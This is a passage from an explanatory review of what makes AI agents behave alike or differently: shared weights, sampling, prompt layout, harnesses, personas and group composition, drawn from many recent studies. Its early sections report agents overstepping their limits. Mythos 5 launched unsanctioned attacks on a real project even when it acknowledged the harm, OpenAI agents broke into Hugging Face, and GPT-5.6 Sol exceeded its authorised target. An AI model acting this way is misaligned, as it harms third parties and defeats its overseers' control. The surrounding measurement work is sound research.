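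A model that cheats in 12 per cent of runs might cheat with probability 0.12 on every task, in which case two runs on the same task would match 79 per cent of the time. Or it might always cheat on 12 per cent of the tasks and never on the rest. Two runs on the same task would then always match, and all the variation would come from the tasks. A tester has to run each task many times to find out which is true.

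Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic repeatedly replayed the AISI incident from a particular point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of the replays, while three other models tested under similar conditions did so in between 0 and 13 per cent.

The replays are better evidence about weights than the original 122 runs because they shared much more of their context. They also show how much context matters. Mythos 5 took some unsanctioned action in 21 per cent of complete runs but began this attack in 83 per cent of replays. Much of what separates a clean run from a bad one therefore seems to happen before the point where the replays begin, although about one replay in six still went differently.

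One reason for caution is that the transcript came from Mythos 5. The other models had to continue from reasoning and actions that they might never have produced themselves, and they might have gone wrong at a different point. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated versions of the original test. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other developers showed similar results. Differences in weights thus affected how common the misconduct was, but it was not confined to one model.

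The ranking of models can also reverse when the task changes. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In AISI's simulation, Astra was much worse than Sol.

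Both results can be correct because the tests put the models in different situations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks. It cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. There may be no single number for how misaligned a model is, and therefore none for how much two models differ in misalignment.

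### Different models with similar answers

We might expect different models to give more varied answers than copies of one model when there is no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots. For their main comparison, they had 25 models answer 100 requests 50 times each, at temperature 1.

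To compare answers, the researchers converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two answers score close to 1 if their embeddings point in nearly the same direction. Answers to unrelated requests typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Sampling changed the wording, but the ideas mostly stayed the same. Different models came close to this level, with an average similarity between pairs of models of 0.71 to 0.82. When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, the 1,250 answers fell into two main groups. In the larger group time was a river, and in the smaller one it was a weaver.

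Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share sources of training data or train on text from each other's models, but developers publish too little about their data to confirm this. Their measure may also miss differences in how models act. An embedding may place "issue the refund" and "do not issue the refund" close together because they are about the same subject and use almost the same words. High scores are good evidence that the models have similar ideas for a slogan or a poem, but weaker evidence that they would make the same decision.

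Multiple-choice questions avoid the difficulty because two answers either match or don't. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models using data from two public leaderboards and a task in which models screened job applicants. They measured how often two models picked the same wrong option on questions both got wrong.

On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The questions have four options, so models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree only a third of the time. Models with the same developer or the same architecture shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they had neither in common. A job applicant who applies to a second firm with a different screening model therefore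 gets less of a fresh chance than it appears.

### Correcting agreement for accuracy

Kim and colleagues set aside the questions that either model got right, because two good models agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, keep all the questions and subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Their measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), is

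κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed agreement and c_exp is the agreement we would expect from two models with the same accuracies but unrelated errors. If the accuracies are a₁ and a₂, and every question has k options, then

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1−a₁)(1−a₂)/(k−1)

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option.

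Two models that are each right on 80 per cent of four-option questions and agree on 76 per cent have an expected agreement of 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653, so κ is (0.76 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.31. For two models that are each right on 95 per cent of questions and agree on 92 per cent, expected agreement is about 0.903 and κ is about 0.17. The second pair agrees more often only because its models are more accurate, and their errors have less in common than the first pair's.

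CAPA also uses the probabilities that models give to the options, not just their top choices. For each question, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random according to its probabilities, and the average over all questions is c_obs. If two copies of one model both give 0.6 to one option and 0.4 to another, their agreement on that question is 0.52, the same as for the two refund agents in the shoe shop. Two copies therefore score κ = 1 only if the model is certain of every answer, because two draws from an uncertain model can differ.

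Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models and found that errors became more similar as models became more capable. They also examined how similarity affects the use of one model to supervise another. Models that graded other models' answers gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the graded models' accuracy. When a strong model learned from a weaker model's answers, it gained more if the two were less similar.

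Some of the shared errors may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two strong models that both give the correct answer will be marked wrong in the same way. As models improve, such questions make up a larger share of their remaining apparent errors, so measured similarity could rise for this reason alone. But a faulty key wouldn't explain why graders favor answers from models similar to themselves. In practice, a grader will miss a mistake that it would have made too, whether or not it runs on the same weights as the model it is grading.

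### On which tasks shared weights matter

Agents with the same weights can behave differently when the task is long, many courses of action are available, and the probability of taking an important one is well above zero and well below one. AISI's cybersecurity tests meet these conditions. GPT-5.5 broke into a network in 2 of 10 attempts, and Astra attacked outside software in 29.2 per cent of runs, so copies in matching setups had different results. If the task is short, or the model is good enough to succeed by any route, copies may differ little except in wording and timing.

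A population can also be homogeneous without shared weights. Different models give similar answers to requests for a metaphor and often make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. They also behave alike on tasks that are easy for all of them. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, notes that GPT-6 Astra completed the Zero Energy task in all 11 runs that AISI could finish, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in all 12 of its runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never completed it, so the similarity holds only among models able to do the task. A setup error also gave both Astra models more access at the start than AISI intended, which may have made the task easier.

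Weights seem to matter more for misconduct. From the same point in a transcript, the rate of misconduct was 83 per cent for Mythos 5 and at most 13 per cent for each of the three other models. A company that replaces half of its agents with another developer's model may therefore gain few new ideas but substantially raise or lower its rate of misconduct.

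## Experiments that change the instructions, the tools or the model

An operator can also keep the weights and change the instructions or tools. Instructions are the easiest to change, and bargaining is a convenient test of their effect because the result is a sum of money. Two studies of bargaining agents seem to contradict each other. In one, who wrote the instructions explains most of the differences in results. In the other, telling an agent to bargain hard had no measurable effect.

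### Hundreds of authors and one used car

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for AI agents that would haggle over a used 2020 Toyota Camry. Each person wrote one set for a buyer's agent and one for a seller's. A seller who made no deal could trade the car in for $18,000, and a buyer could pay a dealer $22,000, so a deal at any price in between gave the two sides $4,000 to share. People could practice in simulated negotiations as often as they liked. Their bonus grew with the surplus their agents won, so they all had the same goal. People in a separate group bargained over the same car themselves.

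eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a web page by a company that sells simulated shoppers, puts the groups at 299 people with agents and 304 without. It adds that all the agents ran on one model, with the same template around each author's text.

Each person's agents met those of many other people, which makes it possible to separate the effect of an author from the effect of the opponent. We can write the seller's share of the surplus when buyer's agent i meets seller's agent j as

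yᵢⱼ = μ + bᵢ + sⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where μ is the average over all pairs, bᵢ and sⱼ are how far the results of this buyer and this seller typically lie from the average, and eᵢⱼ is whatever remains. Suppose seller A gets $1,000 from each of two buyers, while seller B gets $2,000 from the first and $4,000 from the second. The averages for each buyer and seller would lead us to predict $500, $1,500, $2,500 and $3,500, so each prediction is off by $500. The squared errors add up to a sixth of the total squared variation, and the identities of the two parties explain the other five sixths, or 83 per cent.

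In the experiment itself they explained about 73 per cent. eLLMo has a commercial interest in this number, but Bronevetsky's *Agentic Interactions* (2026), a set of notes on a talk by Imas, gives the same one. Chance accounts for at most the remaining 27 per cent, which includes both random sampling and the effect of pairing agents whose instructions happened to suit each other or clash. Only repeated negotiations between the same two agents could separate these two effects.

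According to Imas's slides, the text of the instructions, converted into embeddings, explains 63 per cent of the variation, and the authors' measured characteristics explain 16.9 per cent. The two figures overlap, since what people write depends partly on who they are. (eLLMo claims that the 83 per cent left over by the measured characteristics is all systematic. That can't be right if the authors' identities account for only 73 per cent in total.)

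eLLMo reports that women did worse than men when they sold the car themselves, but women's selling agents did better than men's. The agents differed in this way even though the instructions were their only source of information about the people who wrote them.

When agents bargained for people, the results were at least as spread out as when people bargained directly, even though sharing a model might have made them more alike. eLLMo reports 16.5 per cent more variance, which means a standard deviation only about 8 per cent larger, and *Agentic Interactions* claims greater dispersion only "if anything". The shape of the distribution changed more than its spread. In eLLMo, about 35 per cent of deals between people split the surplus evenly, compared with 14 per cent of deals between agents.

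### Four versions of one market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market for second-hand goods among 69 of the company's employees. Claude, Anthropic's model, interviewed each of them for less than 10 minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic used the answers to write a system prompt for each person's agent. One agent talked like an exasperated cowboy because its owner had asked for that. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in an office chat service without consulting their owners.

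Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, with the same employees and with prompts based on the same interviews. In two versions, all agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on the much smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. Afterwards, the employees exchanged the goods their agents had traded in one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

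In the mixed markets, people closed 2.07 more deals with an Opus agent than with a Haiku agent. This is a large difference, since 186 deals among 69 people come to 5.4 per person, counting each deal for both buyer and seller. The estimate comes from comparing the results of each person who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. For the same item, an Opus seller also got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. The owners hardly noticed the difference, rating the deals of Opus agents 4.05 and those of Haiku agents 4.06 on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides.

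A stronger model can get better results for the people who have it without improving results for the group. The agents closed 782 deals across all four markets, so the three markets other than the real one averaged about 199 deals, and two of those three contained Haiku agents. If Opus created new deals rather than winning them from other agents, we would expect the real market, which was all Opus, to have had more deals than that average, but it had fewer. The estimated price effects also nearly cancel, adding up to a change of 23 cents if buyer and seller both switch from Haiku to Opus.

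The two all-Opus markets had the same people, prompts and weights, so any difference between them was due to chance, including the agents' sampling and the random order in which the software called on them. Once one agent has bought the snowboard, the next one reads about a market without it and acts differently.

Anthropic's article gives a separate total for only one of these two markets, but its figures for all four markets give some indication of how much the outcomes varied. Only 161 items sold at least twice across the four markets. Even if all of them had sold in every market, they would account for only 644 of the 782 deals. Assuming that nothing sold twice in the same market, at least 138 deals therefore involved an item that sold in only one market. Some of these differences may be due to the Haiku agents. Still, the employees could apparently have ended up with rather different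 items if Anthropic had picked another market as the real one.

### Why hard bargaining seemed to make no difference

Anthropic also had Claude read the interviews and mark which people had asked for an aggressive agent. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold or on what a buyer paid. Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the prompt, and calls this "somewhat in tension" with the results of Imas and colleagues.

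An effect can be large even if the result isn't statistically significant. We used Anthropic's estimates and p-values to calculate the approximate 95 per cent intervals in the table, which give the range of effects compatible with the data.

| Outcome | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sells, in percentage points | +6.6 (−0.2 to 13.5) | +5.2 (−7.7 to 18.1) |
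| Price a buyer pays | −$2.45 (−$4.40 to −$0.50) | +$0.56 (−$3.30 to +$4.50) |

The two estimates for the chance of a sale are almost the same. Aggressive instructions may have helped sellers as much as a better model did, or hurt them. An aggressive buyer may also have saved as much as an Opus buyer. The data provide much more evidence about the models because Anthropic assigned them at random and many people had both, whereas each person was aggressive in either all four markets or none.

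Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. When Anthropic adjusts for asking prices, the difference shrinks to about $1 and is no longer significant. This adjustment makes sense if we want to know whether a tough manner alone raises the sale price. But an asking price is also an instruction, so the adjustment removes one of the ways people's instructions to their agents affected their earnings.

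The studies also measured different things. The 73 per cent in *Agentic Interactions* covers everything that distinguishes one author from another, while Project Deal tested a single yes-or-no label. Together, all the characteristics that Imas and colleagues measured explain only about 17 per cent of the variation in their experiment. A single label would probably explain less, and Project Deal's 69 people, trading more than 500 different items, are a small sample for detecting such an effect.

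Who wrote the prompts may matter too. Imas's participants wrote, tested and revised their own strategies, so people who were good at this could do better. In Project Deal, Claude's questions shaped what people said, and the short interviews gave them less chance to use that skill. This could have made the prompts more alike, but nobody has tested this by having the same people use both methods.

The studies also disagree about the effect of models. Imas's slides report that better models made "not much of a difference". If the researchers upgraded the buyers' and sellers' agents together, we would expect this result from Project Deal's price effects, because the two sides' advantages would cancel. To see how a model affects bargaining, we have to give buyers and sellers different models.

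A competition run by Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, offers a better test of prompts because it involved far more negotiations. 253 people wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, at a temperature of 0.2. The agents bargained over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer, about 120,000 times in all. (MIT Sloan, the business school where some of the researchers work, later gave a figure of more than 180,000.)

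Another model rated each set of instructions for warmth on a scale from 0 to 100. Agents with warm instructions reached agreement more often but got less from the deals they made. Agents with dominant instructions got more. In the lease and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading concessions on different issues, warm agents earned more overall because they reached agreement more often. People wrote their own instructions, so those who wrote warmly may also have written better in other ways. Even so, chance alone is unlikely to explain the differences, and all the agents had the same weights.

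Vaccaro and colleagues also estimated how many negotiations they needed to distinguish good prompts from lucky ones. They used data from a preliminary round to simulate 1,000 tournaments at each of several sizes. Agents generally needed 100 to 200 negotiations each before the same prompt won at least 95 per cent of the time. Project Deal's agents closed about five deals each per market. The settings are too different for an exact comparison, but a modestly better prompt could easily have gone unnoticed in Project Deal.

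### Different personas with the same answers

Researchers who want a varied population of agents often give each one its own persona. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this produces variety in *The Chameleon's Limit*. They wrote 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, such as age, country, politics and hobbies, and had eight models play all of them. As each persona, the models filled in a personality questionnaire with 44 statements, judged 131 moral scenarios and introduced themselves. The researchers also had questionnaire answers from 2,058 people in the United States.

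They call it persona collapse when differences between personas disappear from the answers. One of their measures is the effective number of answer options that a population uses,

E = 1 / Σ p_c²

where p_c is the share of personas that choose option c. If everyone chooses the same answer, E is 1, and if half choose one and half another, E is 2. On the questionnaire's five-point scale, people averaged 3.69. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model that its developers trained to play characters from literature, averaged 1.36, because it answered "3" almost 84 per cent of the time.

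A second measure, coverage, is based on combinations of answers. The researchers drew a sphere around each real person's answers, just large enough to reach a fixed number of similar people, and calculated the share of spheres that contained at least one persona. The models' coverage ranged from 6 to 80 per cent. It grew slowly as the researchers increased the number of personas from 50 to 1,100, and stayed far below that of real people.

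Most of the models followed an assigned personality trait much too closely. Xiao and colleagues compared personas that were supposed to be high in a trait with personas that were supposed to be low in it, and divided the difference between the group averages by the spread within the groups. Personality researchers consider a value of 2 huge. Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reached 13.7. Its personas were all either extremely extroverted or extremely introverted.

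The persona's attributes had little effect on answers to the moral scenarios, where they were less directly relevant. Political ideology explained at most 0.5 per cent of the variation in any model's answers. On 17 of the 131 scenarios, the smallest Qwen model gave the same answer for all 1,144 personas. Xiao and colleagues have no human answers to these scenarios, and real conservatives and liberals might also agree on many of them. But 1,144 people of every age and background would be unlikely to agree unanimously on any of them.

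The amount of collapse depended on the task. CoSER-Llama-8B gave the least varied answers to the questionnaire but the widest range of answers on the moral scenarios. Variety didn't always come from differences between personas. MiniMax-M2-Her, a large role-play model, wrote the most complex self-introductions, but 83 per cent of the variation in their language was between repeated samples of the same persona. Most of the models were fairly small, and Xiao and colleagues tested no general-purpose model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the largest models may do better.

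Personas may have mattered less than the bargaining instructions because the personas weren't about the task. *Agentic Interactions* gave its agents instructions for handling the negotiation at hand. A persona's hobbies and home country give a model no guidance on how to judge a moral scenario, and it seems to fall back on its usual answer. So if a group of agents with varied personas does something harmful, the personas may have had nothing to do with it. To find out, a researcher would have to run the same group without the personas.

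### The same persona in another format

Changes that look trivial can have a much larger effect than a new persona. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing.

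Every agent had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff. The researchers changed only the layout, using a paragraph of prose, a bulleted list or a table. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, those with the bulleted list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those with the prose.

The layout also mattered against an opponent that always cooperates, where a small difference can't grow through one defection provoking another. Against this opponent, a player gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting. Agents given the table earned 2 points more per round than agents given the prose, which is the largest gap possible, so they must have defected practically every time while the agents given the prose practically never did.

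The size of the effect depended on the model. The gap between the layouts was about 77 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. A researcher who tested only DeepSeek would conclude that the layout doesn't matter.

Both players in each of these pairs had the same weights and the same persona in the same layout. Matching agents may therefore cooperate or betray each other depending on whether their prompt uses bullet points, so a finding that "copies of GPT-5.2 cooperate" would be incomplete without the prompt. Similarly, if an operator reformats the system prompt of a thousand agents, all of them may change their behaviour at once, even though their weights and the meaning of their instructions have not changed.

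Other choices mattered less. GPT-5.2 cooperated more when the rules described the game in moral terms. Changing how the software displayed the history of earlier rounds usually changed the cooperation rate by less than 10 percentage points. The displays all contained the same history, so we can't infer from this result what happens when two agents remember different events.

Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation. In a network where like-minded agents were slightly more likely to be connected at the start, the share of interactions between agents on the same side rose from 46 to 54 per cent. Lengthening the feed from five posts to ten raised it by nearly 3 more points. Changing who could read whom was enough to change the group's result, even though no agent changed its opinion.

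### The same model in two harnesses

Changing the harness can make a large difference to a model's score, even when the task and the weights stay the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that players have to work out by trial and error, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September 2026 with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

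The harnesses differ in what the model gets back at its next step. With ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra can keep notes it chooses to write. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long. An agent in the standard harness may work out why a door opened, fail to write it down, and have to work it out again ten moves later. In the terms used for the shoe shop, the agents have the same weights, but their different setups give them different contexts from the second step onwards.

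Comparing the two scores doesn't completely isolate the effect of the harness, because Astra ran at its maximum reasoning effort in the standard harness and at a lower setting in the adapter. But the gap is more impressive because the higher score came at the lower setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

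OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives another example besides Astra. OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning between steps and condensed its context, and Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first with the official harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims an even larger jump for Claude Opus 5, from 30.16 per cent to 99.95. This is a vendor's claim about its own harness and would need an independent test on the same puzzles.

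These tests show that agents with the same weights can differ greatly in ability. An agent that forgets its reasoning after each step can't carry out a fifty-step plan, whether the plan is to solve a puzzle or to break into a server. Because the tests measure only ability, they don't show whether a harness makes an agent better or worse behaved.

### Changing only what an agent may do

Experiments that change only an agent's tools or permissions are hard to find. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) comes close. In negotiations among several parties, it distinguishes an AI that proposes moves for a person to decide on, one that comments on the person's own proposals, and one that decides while the person watches. The AI's permissions differ, but so does the person's part in the decision, so either could cause a difference in results.

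*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) is about how a user's presence changes an agent's behaviour in negotiation. It warns that the misaligned behaviours it identifies could do harm if they occurred in agents that negotiate for real users. A user's presence is different from a permission, though the two often go together because a user who is present can refuse to approve a step.

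One difficulty is that removing a tool usually changes the model's context too, because the model reads a description of its tools. Another is that some effects are trivial. If the shoe shop takes away its agents' power to issue refunds, refunds fall to zero, and we learn nothing about the agents. It would be more useful to compare their other behavior. They might pass more customers to a human, promise refunds they can't give, or look for another way to send the money.

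A cleaner experiment would give all agents the same list of tools and have the harness reject some agents' refund requests. Before the first rejection, agents that had the same conversation could differ only through sampling. Any larger difference afterwards would be an effect of the rejection.

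## Small-group experiments with uniform and mixed groups

In a group, copies with the same setup soon have different contexts, because each agent meets different neighbours, reads different messages and may write its own notes. Researchers have measured how much the copies diverge as a result, and whether agents running on different models differ more.

### How copies grow apart

In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) placed ten agents at random on an empty 50-by-50 grid. All ran on Llama 2, a small open model that Meta released in 2023, with the same instructions and no assigned personality. At each step, an agent wrote a message to everyone within five squares, updated a summary of its recent situation, and then moved one square or stayed put. The summary, which started empty, was its only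 memory. The prompt also told each agent its number and coordinates, so the agents had almost the same setup but were never in quite the same state.

An agent's position determined whose messages it read. In the first step, agent 0 used the hashtag #cooperation. Agent 1, which was nearby, adopted it, and so did agent 8 when it joined them later. The agents also invented things that weren't on the grid. One cluster wrote about a cave and a hill, and another about treasure and trees.

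To compare these texts, the researchers converted them into embeddings and plotted them in two dimensions. The messages clustered around a few topics because agents that talked to each other wrote about similar things. The agents' private memories varied much more from agent to agent.

The agents also took a Myers-Briggs test, which uses 93 questions to sort people into 16 personality types. Before the first step, eight of the ten agents gave identical answers to every question, and nine had the same type. After 100 steps, the group included five types, and no agent still had its original type.

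The test exaggerates small changes. An agent's type depends on whether it scores above or below the midpoint on each of four scales, and the agents started near the midpoint on three of them. An agent that moves from 49 to 51 per cent on one scale changes type.

Conversation, too, explains only part of the change. Takata and colleagues also ran the simulation with a message range of zero, so that no agent heard from any other. Agents that could exchange messages ended up with more types. But the most common type was the same at every range, including zero, and it differed from the type that nearly all agents had at the start of the main run. An agent apparently answers differently once it has a summary of its own past to read, even if it has heard from no other agent.

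Tests at two moments can't show whether a difference lasts. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) follows agents from round to round in a guessing game. Ten agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each name a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see each other's guesses or know the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

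Agents that all act alike can get stuck. Suppose the target is 57. If all ten agents guess 5, the sum is 50, which is too low. If they all then guess 6, the sum is 60, which is too high, and they may alternate between the two forever. Some agents have to change their guesses while others keep theirs, so the game poses the same problem as electing a leader among identical processors. In preliminary tests with 7,150 groups, the odds of success were about 50 per cent higher at a temperature of 1 than at 0. We would expect this if random draws help copies to act differently.

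In the main experiment, Riedl gave 200 groups a plain prompt with the rules. Another 200 groups also got a different persona for each agent, and a further 200 got personas and an instruction to think about what other agents might do. To find lasting differences, Riedl compared each guess with an equal share of the target. We can split yᵢₜ, the gap between agent i's guess in round t and that share, into parts, as with the car negotiations:

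yᵢₜ = μ + rₜ + aᵢ + eᵢₜ

Here rₜ is what all agents do in round t (for example, all guessing higher after "too low"), and aᵢ is agent i's own habit of guessing high or low. As before, μ is the average and eᵢₜ is the remainder. If the equation fits a group's guesses significantly better with aᵢ than without it, some agents consistently guess higher than others. Another version also lets each agent's guesses drift up or down at their own rate.

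Riedl also shuffled the data in two ways. One shuffle breaks the link between guesses and particular agents. The other shifts the agents' guesses in time, which preserves each agent's habits but disrupts their coordination. If a pattern disappears only under the first shuffle, it depends on which agent made which guess.

More groups had lasting differences between agents with personas than with the plain prompt, and more still had them when agents also had to think about the other agents. Riedl attributes the differences in plain groups to noise and temporary drift from sampling. A group counts as differentiated if either of two tests gives a p-value below 0.05, which would happen by chance in up to about 10 per cent of groups. The comparison between prompts is therefore more informative than the share of differentiated groups under any one prompt. Agents used their personas even though these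 were not about the game, and one agent compared wrangling numbers to corralling cattle. Even so, the three kinds of groups didn't differ significantly in how often they hit the target.

Agents in the plain groups all had the same setup, while agents in the other groups shared only their weights and the rules of the game. So copies with the same setup behaved differently from one another but didn't settle into lasting roles, at least when they all got the same feedback. In Takata and colleagues' simulation, each agent also had private notes and its own neighbours, which may have preserved early differences. Neither experiment measured misalignment, since no behaviour on the grid or in the guessing game counts as harmful.

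### Same-model groups and mixed groups

Different weights may add to these differences. El Kandoussi (2026), in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, had seven models discuss how to build a food delivery app for €50,000 in three months. The system prompt gave each agent only a neutral nickname, such as Agent-A, and a list of the others. An eighth member ran on a model that its host had retired, so it produced only error notices. Eight copies of LLaMA 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, had the same discussion. The study covers 208 conversations and 13,786 messages, with variations in prompts, tasks and other settings.

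Two other models marked each message for five behaviours: writing filler of under 15 words, commenting on the conversation itself, giving a task to a named agent, naming at least two specific technologies, and agreeing with a named agent. A mark counted only if both models made it. A person who coded 609 of the messages mostly agreed with the marks.

An agent's profile is a list of five numbers, one for how often it shows each behaviour. El Kandoussi compares two profiles u and v by their cosine similarity,

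cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (√Σuᵢ² × √Σvᵢ²)

and averages over all pairs of agents. Suppose one agent gives tasks in 20 per cent of its messages, agrees in 10 per cent, and shows none of the other behaviours. A second agent gives tasks in 40 per cent and agrees in 20 per cent. Their similarity is 1, because the proportions are the same. A third agent gives tasks in 10 per cent and agrees in 20 per cent, and its similarity to each of the others is 0.8. Agents with no behaviour in common score 0.

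| Group | System prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Seven models | Nickname and list of others | 0.56 |
| Seven models | Nickname only | 0.56 |
| Seven models | List of others only | 0.68 |
| Seven models | Real model names | 0.77 |
| Eight copies of one model | Nickname and list of others | 0.85 |
| Seven models | Empty | 0.89 |

The measure reflects the mix of an agent's behaviours but not their amount, so the second agent in the example counts as identical to the first although it does everything twice as often. It also leaves out most of the content. An agent that tells a colleague to test the payment system and one that tells a colleague to steal card numbers are both recorded as giving a task, so a group could become dangerous without any change in its score.

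Chance lowers the score too. Agents write about 11 messages per conversation, and an agent that gives tasks in 20 per cent of its messages on average would give none in about 9 per cent of conversations. Even agents with identical habits would therefore score below 1, so the 0.85 for copies probably understates how alike they are.

The gap between mixed groups and copies is too large to be due to chance, but changing the prompt had effects of a similar size. Replacing nicknames with real model names raised similarity by 0.21, while the gap between mixed groups and copies was 0.29. With real names, all agents mentioned more technologies, gave fewer tasks and agreed less often. With an empty prompt, seven different models were about as similar as eight copies of one. This may be partly because agents that don't know each other's names can hardly give a task to a named agent or agree with one.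 It isn't clear which part of the prompt matters, because removing only the list had no effect and removing only the nickname had no statistically significant effect.

El Kandoussi also ran each of the seven models alone. Only 4.2 per cent of their messages showed any of the five behaviours, compared with 64.3 per cent in groups, and El Kandoussi concludes that the differences emerge from interaction. But some of that drop was inevitable, because an agent running alone has no colleague to agree with. Better evidence comes from how often agents named technologies, which they could do just as well alone. That rate fell from 39 per cent in groups to 4 per cent alone.

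All the copies came from one model, and another model's copies might have been more or less alike. The uniform and mixed groups also differed in more than weights, because only the mixed groups had a broken member. In 6 of the 21 standard conversations, other agents reacted to the failure without instructions to do so, sometimes by redistributing the missing agent's work.

In *NomicLaw*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) tested ten models in groups of five copies of one model and in mixed groups of ten different models. The groups wrote laws for problems such as a collision involving a self-driving car. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a rule, justified it and voted for one proposal, which could be its own. All agents could see each other's earlier proposals, reasons and votes. Agents in every group shared instructions and settings, but only the copies also shared weights.

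Copies voted for themselves more often than agents in mixed groups did. Llama 2 did so in 87 per cent of rounds and Qwen3 in 74 per cent, whereas no model exceeded 44 per cent in mixed groups. Copies returned a vote from the previous round 45 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent in mixed groups. They also changed their vote less often between rounds, and their arguments relied more on justice.

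The mixed groups were twice as large, which accounts for some of these differences. An agent that votes at random picks itself 20 per cent of the time in a group of five and 10 per cent in a group of ten. Group size can't explain Llama 2's 87 per cent, but it fully explains why the density of votes was 0.25 among copies and 0.11 in mixed groups, which Hota and Jokinen interpret as a sign of closer mutual support among copies. If each of n agents casts one vote, the density is n/(n(n−1)), or 1/(n−1), whoever they vote for. That is 1/4 for five agents and 1/9 for ten.

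Weaker models also reportedly did better among their own copies. Each Gemma 3 agent won an average of 1 per cent of rounds in mixed groups and 19 per cent in groups made up only of Gemma 3 agents. But every winner in a group of five Gemma 3 agents is a Gemma 3 agent, so the average can reach 20 per cent even if none of them is persuasive.

The scoring may have encouraged agents to vote for themselves. A winning proposal earned 10 points, and a tie earned 5 points each. If every agent gets the points for a tie, five agents that all vote for themselves earn 25 points per round together, while a group that agrees on a law earns 10. Llama 2's copies each won only 6 per cent of rounds, so they chose a law in about 30 per cent of rounds. They usually failed as a legislature, but they may have been responding sensibly to their reward. Hota and Jokinen measured how agents vote and argue, not misalignment.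 With one run per model and problem, they did no significance tests for the same-model groups.

### Groups that share a value

*On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) varied the mix of values in a community of agents, which neither of the earlier comparisons controlled. It used Schwartz's theory, which divides human values into ten kinds, including benevolence, power and tradition. The agents interacted freely and wrote a constitution.

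Huang and colleagues found that diversity made the agents' values more stable and led them to invent more creative principles. The benefits diminished as diversity increased, and extreme diversity made communities unstable. Stability isn't the same as alignment, since a group could hold cruel values steadily.

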